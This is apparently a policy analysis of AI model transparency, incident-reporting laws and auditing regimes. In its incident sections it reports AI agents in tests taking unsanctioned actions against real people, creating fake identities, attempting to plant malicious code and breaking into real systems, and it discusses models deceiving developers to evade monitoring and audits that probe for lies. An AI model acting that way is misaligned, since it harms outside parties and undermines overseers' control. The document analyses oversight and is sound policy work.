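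A hash also covers only the files that went into it, so an unchanged hash on Replicate doesn't show whether a developer elsewhere has rewritten its system prompt. A developer that wanted useful hashes would publish one for each part of the product: the weights, the system prompt, each classifier and the routing rules. If it then changed a classifier, only that classifier's hash would change, and outsiders would know which part had changed. For a short text such as a system prompt, the developer should add a secret random value before calculating the hash, because outsiders could otherwise guess likely texts until one matched.

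The developer of a closed model could also publish a hash of the weights in the system card at launch, because a hash reveals practically nothing about the weights. If an inspector later got access to the company's servers, she could calculate the hash of the running model and compare it with the published one. The inspection would still be necessary, but the hash stops the company from changing its account of which model it tested.

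### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms like "material" and "substantial" give developers too much discretion. They would replace them with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A score on a set of ability tests moves past a threshold; refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests; or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model fully again, and possibly have its legal classification reconsidered |
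| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer changes the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing per answer, or the way the model splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

One criticism of current duties is that they apply mainly to the weights. This is fair to say of the Commission's one-third rule and California's definitions, but less so of the EU Code, which lists new tools and extra computing as grounds for an update and requires the system prompt in the Model Report. The component trigger would still improve on the Code, because the developer would not have to decide first whether a change was material.

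The GPT-4o update is a good test of the scheme. It mainly changed how the model responded to people, so it might not have changed any capability score. The safety tests would have caught it only if they included something like the message about medication. The update would probably have met the drift trigger, since the model's tone changed across many answers, but that trigger would have required only a documentation update. Under the Code, a material change in the model's tendencies can require a full assessment before release. The capability trigger needs a similar provision for behavior.

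The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, and Abraham and Bucknall do not specify values for them. Suppose a regulator sets the capability threshold at a gain of five percentage points on a hacking test. A developer that compares each version only with the one before could make three updates of four points each, raising the score by 12 points without a new evaluation. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would prevent this, because the second update would cross the threshold.

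Random variation also complicates drift tests. If an update doubles a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2% to 4%, a tester needs about 1,140 prompts before the update and the same number after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 100 prompts each time, the tester would usually miss it. A tester who compares 100 different measures at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five to appear to have changed even if none had.

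Developers could also tune their models to do well on the fixed tests while behavior changes in ways the tests don't measure. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving secret tests to qualified outsiders, and accept that neither would fully solve the problem. If the tests are secret, a developer cannot tell in advance whether an update will trigger a duty to report. It would be fairer to base the duty on public tests and use secret ones to check whether the public tests still work.

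The reporting burden depends mostly on which component changes trigger a report. A developer that adjusts its filters and routing twenty times a week would log about a thousand changes a year. Software could write most of these entries, but few people would read them, and an entry showing that a filter had become weaker could help attackers. The developer could publish the date and the part that changed, and keep the details for regulators. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recommends comprehensive assessments for updates that add abilities or features, and simplified ones or none for minor improvements. It also recommends encouraging safety updates. This makes sense for urgent filter fixes, which should not wait for paperwork, but a developer can call almost any change a safety improvement.

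Both works point out that makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to report or reassess significant changes. But those products change much less often than AI models. The capability trigger creates a more serious burden, because a developer has to test every update to find out whether it needs a full evaluation. A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to run a short screening test on every update, like the lighter evaluations OpenAI describes.

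The triggers work least well for open-weight models. After a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, reduce its precision or remove its refusals, and offer it under the original name. The original developer can't log changes it doesn't know about. Abraham and Bucknall leave this problem to future work. Hosts could report the changes covered by the component trigger, since they know which precision, prompts and filters they use, and Together AI already discloses precision. But a host that runs thousands of customers' modified models could not fully evaluate each one, and people who run a model on their own computers have no host to report for them.

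## Reports on use, misuse and incidents

Usage figures cover ordinary activity, such as how many people write software with a model and in which countries. Misuse reports describe people who break the developer's rules, for example by writing phishing emails with a chatbot. Incident reports cover serious events, whether caused by a person or by the model itself. California, New York, Illinois and the EU require incident reports. The three states don't require developers to publish how people actually use or misuse a model, because the transparency report covers only intended uses.

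### Incident duties and deadlines

The California Legislature defines a critical safety incident as any of these four events:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit this behavior

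The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois act repeat this definition. The EU's Code of Practice instead sets deadlines by type of harm.

| Regime | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that it occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
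| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
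| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model escaped control and permanently disabled a European hospital's computers, and that a patient died. If other patients are still in danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The AI Office should receive a report by Wednesday, and New York and Illinois should receive theirs by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California's report is not due until 16 March, but a developer that operates in all these places gains little from the longer deadline.

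The reporting periods also start at different points. Under California's law, a company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident while it was still investigating. That argument is weaker under New York's law, because the State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The Code covers cases where a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

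The states ask only for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain statement and whether internal use was involved. The copy of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute requires much more of signatories. The first report covers the victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role and the signatory's response. The signatory then updates this report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report analyzes the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

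On 4 November 2025, the European Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has also stated that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

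The public will see very little of this information. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized annual totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, an office that receives one report in a year could hardly describe it without identifying the company.

### What the state definition leaves out

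Most of the state definition requires an injury. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the incident to the states, even though it could never get the weights back. A signatory of the Code would have five days to report the theft. California's act also contains a wider definition that includes property damage, but it appears in the whistleblower provisions, where it helps determine which employees are protected.

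Financial harm is harder to classify. If a model acting alone stole $20 million from a bank, the loss would be far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk, so on the most natural reading the theft wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk materializing. But the text doesn't settle the question, and an official could argue that any harm counts if the danger was potentially that large.

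The definition is also a poor fit for harm to individual users. Suppose the ChatGPT user who wrote about stopping medication had ended up in hospital after the model's praise. A model that flatters people because of how its developer trained it is not out of control in the ordinary sense. The Code is more likely to cover this case because it includes serious harm to a person's mental or physical health.

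### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

UK AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with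 no known real-world harm. The project's developer had refused the malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

This was probably not a critical safety incident under California law, even if both models exceed the computing threshold. Nobody took any model weights. The agents were arguably out of control, since they did things nobody had authorized, but loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic risks, but this one is not known to have caused any harm.

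The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because it does not require an injury. But it covers deception against the developer, and Mythos 5 deceived strangers on the internet. The controls it escaped were also the institute's, not Anthropic's. The exception for tests would not have settled whether the clause applied, because the institute was measuring hacking, not whether a model would deceive its developer.

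If the event had qualified, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to report it, because the act places that duty on developers, not testers. Either company could have told California anyway, and the public might never know. The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the activity ended and within the 15 days that California allows for reporting.

The event looks like a near miss under the EU Code, which defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A near miss doesn't need its own incident report, but it can require the developer to update its Model Report.

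In other tests that summer, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three such incidents, disclosed on 30 July, and a later Anthropic review covers four, all in evaluations built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Break-ins like these would probably not be reportable in California without an injury or catastrophic harm. Under the Code, a signatory would have five days to report a serious breach.

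The deception clause is more likely to cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and then hacked Hugging Face. That would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how far the incident demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

### Whether to require reports of near misses

New York's rule was originally broader. The RAISE Act as first signed counted several kinds of event as a "safety incident" if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm followed. The text on the legal website Counsel Stack lists a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorized use. The UK test might well have qualified. The March 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's.

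The narrower definition has some advantages. A company can usually tell whether someone was injured, but engineers may honestly disagree about whether a strange test result is evidence of greater risk. Under a broader definition, officials could receive so many reports that they miss the important ones, and developers that had to report every alarming test might run fewer tests. The UK conditions were also artificial, and the institute urged "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident, The Record reported.

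But a government that hears only about injuries learns of a danger after it has hurt someone. The UK incident was informative because it came early. According to Axios, the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. A state emergency office should want to know about this behavior, but it had to rely on the institute's decision to publish.

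A narrow rule on reporting near misses would avoid most of the drawbacks. It could give developers, say, 30 days to report any case in which a model acted without permission against people or systems outside a test. This would leave out ordinary bad test results and wouldn't require anyone to estimate catastrophic risk. The rule would also need to cover what developers learn from outside testers, as in the UK case.

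Incident-reporting rules work only if companies look for incidents. Anthropic scanned old transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The institute went back through about 40,000 of its own transcripts. State deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or learns the relevant facts, so a company that never searches may never have to report. The Code partly addresses this by committing signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

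### Threat reports and account bans

Reports on misuse are mostly voluntary in the United States. In a typical threat report, an AI company describes a group it caught, what the group was trying to do and how the company stopped it. In a late 2025 review of developers' practices, the Future of Life Institute listed eight such reports from OpenAI since February 2024, two from Anthropic in 2025, one from Google and none from xAI. Meta published quarterly reports about misuse of its platforms but none about its frontier models. In China, the Interim Measures require companies to report illegal content and user misuse to the authorities.

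Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because companies can describe only the cases they detected and they choose which of those to publish. Companies also can't see what people do with downloaded weights on their own computers. A rise in published cases may reflect more misuse, better detection or a larger investigations team.

Some companies also publish totals. Anthropic's transparency hub gives the number of accounts banned for breaking its usage policy, appeals processed, reports made of child sexual abuse material and law enforcement requests received. A ban count measures accounts rather than people or harm, so a spammer with 500 banned accounts adds 500 to the total, while someone who used one account to get help with a weapon adds one.

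Comparing companies is harder still. Imagine that company A has 100 million accounts and bans 200,000 of them, or 0.2%, while company B has 10 million and bans 50,000, or 0.5%. Company B appears to have the bigger problem. But suppose that A catches only a fifth of its abusive accounts and B catches four fifths. The true figures are then

A: 200,000 / 0.2 = 1,000,000 abusive accounts, or 1% of the total

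B: 50,000 / 0.8 = 62,500 abusive accounts, or 0.625% of the total,

and the order reverses. Nobody outside the companies knows the detection rates, and the companies can only estimate them. Their rules differ as well, so the same request might lead to a ban at one company and a polite refusal at the other. A company could make its figures more useful by separating automated spam from dangerous requests, and by stating how many accounts were active and when its rules or detection methods changed.

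Developers share some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

### Published usage studies

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies, researchers and civil society groups, studied what developers document after releasing a model. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya drew on working groups and a workshop to identify four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on the models' effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They then looked for evidence that developers had adopted these practices.

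The report found little public information on the use and misuse of AI models or on related incidents. Developers collected some of this information but generally did not share it, even in aggregate. Companies that control access to their models monitored for abuse but seldom published summaries of what they found. Most also offered ways to send feedback but did not report what users sent. Outsiders did much of the work on usage, labor and the environment. The report uses traffic figures from January 2025 and predates the state laws, so practice may have improved since.

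Pratt and Tanjaya single out Anthropic's usage reporting as an early example to build on. Anthropic's Clio tool uses an AI model to summarize conversations and group them by topic, so that analysts can study patterns without reading individual chats. The WildChat researchers instead gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and publish their conversations. Outsiders can check the WildChat data directly, but people who know strangers will read their messages may avoid asking about their health or their marriage.

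Usage figures from different studies can disagree because they count different things. If ten out of 100 conversations are about programming and have 30 messages each, while the other 90 have two messages each, programming makes up 10% of the conversations but 62.5% of the messages (300 of 480). A study of a consumer chatbot also excludes what businesses do through the API, where one customer's software may send more requests in an hour than a person does in a year. Readers need to know at least the unit counted, the dates, the products included and how the company sorted conversations into topics.

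### What deployers and hosts know

Much of the most useful information never reaches the developer. For example, a lender might build a debt-advice assistant on another company's model, rented through a cloud host. The host knows how many requests the assistant sends and which filters are on, but its contract may forbid it from reading the requests. The lender, as the deployer, knows who the customers are and may learn months later that one of them lost a home after following bad advice from the assistant. The developer may have no access to this information.

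Pratt and Tanjaya conclude that deployers may be best placed to collect usage information and developers to combine and publish it. But privacy rules and competition may prevent deployers from passing it on, and nobody has settled who is responsible, which results in what they call "finger-pointing". Collecting this information is even harder for open-weight models, because many different people adapt and run them, and there was little sign that anyone was tracking their use.

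A conversation about a rare illness in a small town can identify the patient even after names are removed. Totals can also compromise privacy. A table of usage by 50 countries, 20 industries and 30 purposes has 30,000 cells, so a sample of 100,000 conversations would average about three per cell. A cell with one conversation might describe a single employee at a single firm. A developer can merge categories or leave out small cells, but this hides rare uses, which may include the most dangerous ones.

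Pratt and Tanjaya recommend technical privacy protections, data-sharing contracts, tools that let users consent to research, and possibly legal protection for academics who study the data. These measures would help most with usage statistics. Incident reports need less personal information, and the state laws could make better use of them. Those laws require only developers to report, although a deployer may file a report as a member of the public. The Code goes a little further by requiring signatories to tell deployers and users about available reporting channels. A developer could require deployers and hosts by contract to pass on, within a day, the date, the model version, the harm and a short account of events. In most cases they could do this without sharing any customer conversations.

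## Audits and other independent checks

Developers write nearly all of these reports themselves, and California doesn't require anyone else to check them. This is probably the biggest weakness of the state's law, SB 53. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it uses outside assessors, but its transparency report can lawfully state that none were involved. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can punish only those it discovers. Employees might report a test that managers deliberately skipped, and the act protects some who do, but they can't report a mistake that nobody at the company has noticed.

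Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Publishing more would therefore not be enough on its own. Someone independent has to see these details and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains this promise:

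> Before deployment, we test whether the release version, with its safeguards switched off, can break into a company's network. If more than 10% of attempts succeed, the chief safety officer must approve extra protections before launch.

The developer launches the model on 1 March. It reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, or 7.5%, and says it followed its framework. The auditor has to check this claim.

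The auditor uses the framework as the standard and breaks the company's promise into questions with definite answers. These include whether the company tested the version it released, whether the safeguards were off during the test, whether the test finished before launch, and whether the score is correct.

To answer them, she needs access to the model, the test logs, the unredacted test report, the record of which weights went live on 1 March, and the staff who ran the test.

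She starts her own tests with the records. She calculates hashes of the weights the company tested and the weights it released, and the two hashes differ. The company ran its test on 10 February and then trained the model for nine more days. She repeats the test on the released version, and 36 of 200 attempts succeed. That is 18%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 23%, so the released version was over the limit.

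She finds that the company tested the wrong version and launched without an approval that its framework required. When she asks why, she learns that the last nine days of training dealt with writing style, so the engineers assumed this training couldn't affect hacking. The company's public claim was wrong, although nobody had lied.

In her report, she describes the deviation and the company's explanation. She recommends that the release software block any weights whose hash doesn't match a tested version. The public copy might leave out how the model broke in.

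### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose the company had tested the right version and it had succeeded in 16 of 200 attempts, or 8%. That is below the framework's 10% limit, so an auditor checking compliance would find no violation. But a criminal who ran this model against 1,000 similar networks could expect to get into about 80 of them. To judge whether the 10% limit is adequate, the auditor needs a standard from outside the framework, such as a law, an industry norm or an expert estimate of the damage.

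The framework in the example is also inadequate because it sets no minimum number of attempts. After 3 successes in 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the company could have followed its framework and still not known whether its model was over the limit.

Compliance audits can favor companies that promise less. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine gets a deviation on its record, while one that promises two and runs both gets a clean report. Brundage and colleagues list this among the most urgent problems, warning that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The verification organizations in the proposed FRONTIER Act would also judge whether safeguards are good enough.

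An auditor who may only check compliance could still list the promises that are too vague to test. For example, an auditor could not show that a company had broken a promise to "take appropriate steps to secure model weights". Publishing the list would give companies a reason to make their promises specific enough to test.

### Who has to undergo a check

| Scheme | Is a check compulsory? | What the outsider examines | Key date |
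|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, annual audit | Yes, for large developers | The company's compliance with its framework and the act's reporting rules | Starts 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | No | The risks of an AI system, if a company asks | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | No | Compliance with state law, where an audit takes place | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
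| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | The model | In effect since August 2025 |
| White House Accord | Promised, without penalties | Whether the company's internal controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

#### Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes the audit provisions as the prominent difference between three otherwise very similar state laws. A company that becomes a large developer after the audit requirement takes effect has 90 days before it must comply.

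Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor examines compliance with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would not have to check whether the company reported an incident within 72 hours. The auditor could still check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its framework.

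The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff. But the text does not expressly prohibit a firm from auditing a framework it helped write, or from sending someone who recently worked for the developer.

The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or removing copies. These rules protect secrets, but they make detailed work harder because she can't compare hundreds of log entries from memory. It is unclear whether "materials" include the model. The auditor in the example could read the February logs, but she might have to argue for permission to run her 200 attempts on the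 released version.

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. It must also explain the audit methods and list everyone who took part, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the text also provides for redactions in that case. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

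The act does not set a date for finishing the audit. A large developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the 30 days start only when the report arrives. A company that hired its first auditor in late 2028 might publish nothing until well into 2029.

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any developer to have an audit.

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state has recognized as expert in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition by 1 January 2028, and procedures for suspending an organization that misrepresents its work or loses its independence. The final text expressly does not require anyone to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A press release from the office of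 Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

Developers have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer that expects lawsuits may find the audit worth the fee.

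From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law to register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors submit their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. Registration does not test competence, but the state can remove auditors who break the rules.

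These rules are stricter than Illinois's on independence. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the company. They may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job there while working on the audit. The final law dropped an earlier draft's ban on auditors joining the company for 12 months after the audit.

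AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, including material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This rule is valuable because if a developer refused to let an auditor run its model, readers would learn that the auditor had relied on the logs. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of some of these rules.

California requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, which conflicts with an Illinois rule that lets a developer stop its auditor from taking anything away. A firm that conducts one audit for both states could perhaps resolve this by storing its evidence in a sealed archive at the developer's offices.

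The timing is awkward because Illinois's audits begin on the same day that California's criteria are due, and a year before its registry. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are useful for sampling records and documenting evidence but don't specify how many attempts a hacking test needs or how hard the testers should try. The first auditors will have to decide this themselves, and two of them could reach different verdicts on the same company.

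#### The EU Code

The outside evaluators that the EU Code requires for most new models test the model itself. Unlike Illinois's auditors, they don't give an opinion on whether the company kept the promises in its framework.

In the example, an outside evaluator who received the 10 February version could have measured its hacking ability accurately without learning that the company released a different version. But the evaluator would have finished before launch, when the company could still fix the model. An annual auditor might discover the mistake a year after customers started using the model.

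#### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into systems
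2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord itself had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December. The White House listed the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

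The companies set no deadline for completing the audits. They also agreed to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against. The board committees may well meet before any auditor has reported.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and it carries no penalties for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called it morally binding. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover very different work. One company could hire a firm to examine its decisions over a year, while another could pay for two weeks of tests on one model.

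Even so, the accord may help the companies prepare for Illinois. Five of the six companies make well-known frontier models, and a company that hires an auditor now will have a year to identify missing records.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor is an employee who checks other employees' work. In the example, engineers run the hacking test. An internal auditor from another department would check that they tested the right version, and an external auditor would later check both the test and the internal auditor's work.

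Internal auditors can act sooner than outsiders because they already have security clearance inside the company and can attend release meetings. One of them could have compared the two hashes on 28 February and stopped the launch. They can also check every release, while an outside firm may have time only for a small sample, which could easily miss the few updates that lacked a required test.

The weakness of internal auditors is that the company employs them and can dismiss or ignore them. It helps if they answer to a board committee instead of the executive whose product they are checking. The EU Code takes this approach, and its signatories commit to making someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for giving the board assurance about how the company manages risk. But an internal audit does not give outsiders independent evidence, and they usually don't see the result.

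The accord separates the people who run the controls from the team that checks them. The December commitment makes this separation less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is part of running the controls, so a company could meet the deadline by giving both jobs to one team, which would then be checking its own work.

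### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" on its own tells readers little about how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, each with its own depth of access:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What the result can establish | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its API, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; the company's written statements | How one system behaves in tests; the auditor takes much of the rest on trust | Now |
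| 2: moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews across departments | Whether the company ran its tests as described and how it really makes decisions; can catch mistakes, but is less likely to catch fraud | Predicted for early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardizing methods |
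| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; more continuous monitoring; authority to examine any area of concern | Subtle errors across the company, and a better chance of detecting deliberate deception | Not yet |
| 4: very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | That the company is not materially deceiving the auditor; strong enough to support a treaty | Not yet |

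Under the proposal, every frontier developer should start at level 1, and those with the most advanced models should soon move up to level 2. "Frontier" here means no more than a year behind the best models, and the proposal is mainly for models whose weights are not public.

The audit in the example needs level 2 because the auditor repeats the company's test and compares the tested version with the released one. Auditors at this level would also develop statistical signatures, which are patterns in how a model answers. They could compare the signature of the model they examined with that of the public product to check whether customers were getting the same model. This would begin to fill the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found at all nine developers they studied.

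Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor might approve the public chatbot while staff use an internal version with far wider permissions. A company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model might refuse a dangerous request in a chat but help once other software splits the task into harmless-looking steps. Or the company might protect its API but store its weights insecurely, so a thief could use the model without any of its safeguards.

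For the same reason, they would have auditors state the assumptions behind each audit, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An annual opinion doesn't fit this well, because a developer that releases a model every two months could be on its sixth by the next audit. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor for changes in between.

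Several contributors work for organizations that test or assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if there were more auditing. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. Their interest matters less for the levels themselves, since the levels would also let a reader see that an audit was shallow.

### The Hugging Face investigation

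After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the only outside investigation lasted six days. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

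This investigation covered one incident, so it isn't fair to judge it as a full audit. But it was shorter than even a level 1 audit, and the company under investigation had a say in the questions, the access and the published text.

METR's investigation also depended on OpenAI's resources. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The credits were probably necessary, since few nonprofits could spend that much on six days' work. But an investigator who relies on free credits can do only as much work as the company will fund. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and it might share that model's blind spots.

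### What more access is worth

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor could compensate for limited access by using more data or computing power. In three experiments, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many of the model's answers it received, and how large the probe was. They ran every combination 64 times.

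A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. The probe received only the model's final answer at the lowest level of access. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the activity in the layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

The first task was to estimate the gap in how a model treated two groups of people, which ranged from 0 to 1, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. For larger probes, more answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in a model's answers, so the auditor mostly needs many of them.

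The second task was to catch a cheating developer, who sometimes answered the auditor's question with the model's answer to a different one. The probe's score is how often it ranked a random fake above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final answers, the probe scored about 0.5, however much data or computing it had. Access to the model's internal scores behind those answers added 0.08 on average, access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Going beyond about 100 questions per model improved the results little.

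The third job was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers scored it in the same way:

| Conversations available to the auditor | No access to layers | Access to one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Access to the activity from one layer helped more than thirty times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, except in Mistral, one of the four models. This suggests that a company that won't hand over its weights could compromise by giving the auditor the activity from a single layer.

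However, the lie detectors worked well only on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on those lies but 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, they did no better than chance on two of the models. Auditors don't know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

The experiments are a better guide to which resources matter than to exact amounts. The models in the first two were tiny, with five inputs each, and "computing" meant the size of the probe, not the computation needed to run the audited model, which used up METR's credits. But the experiments show that a single rule on access would suit some audits badly. A regulator checking for discrimination should demand many answers from the model, while one checking for cheating should demand a look inside it.

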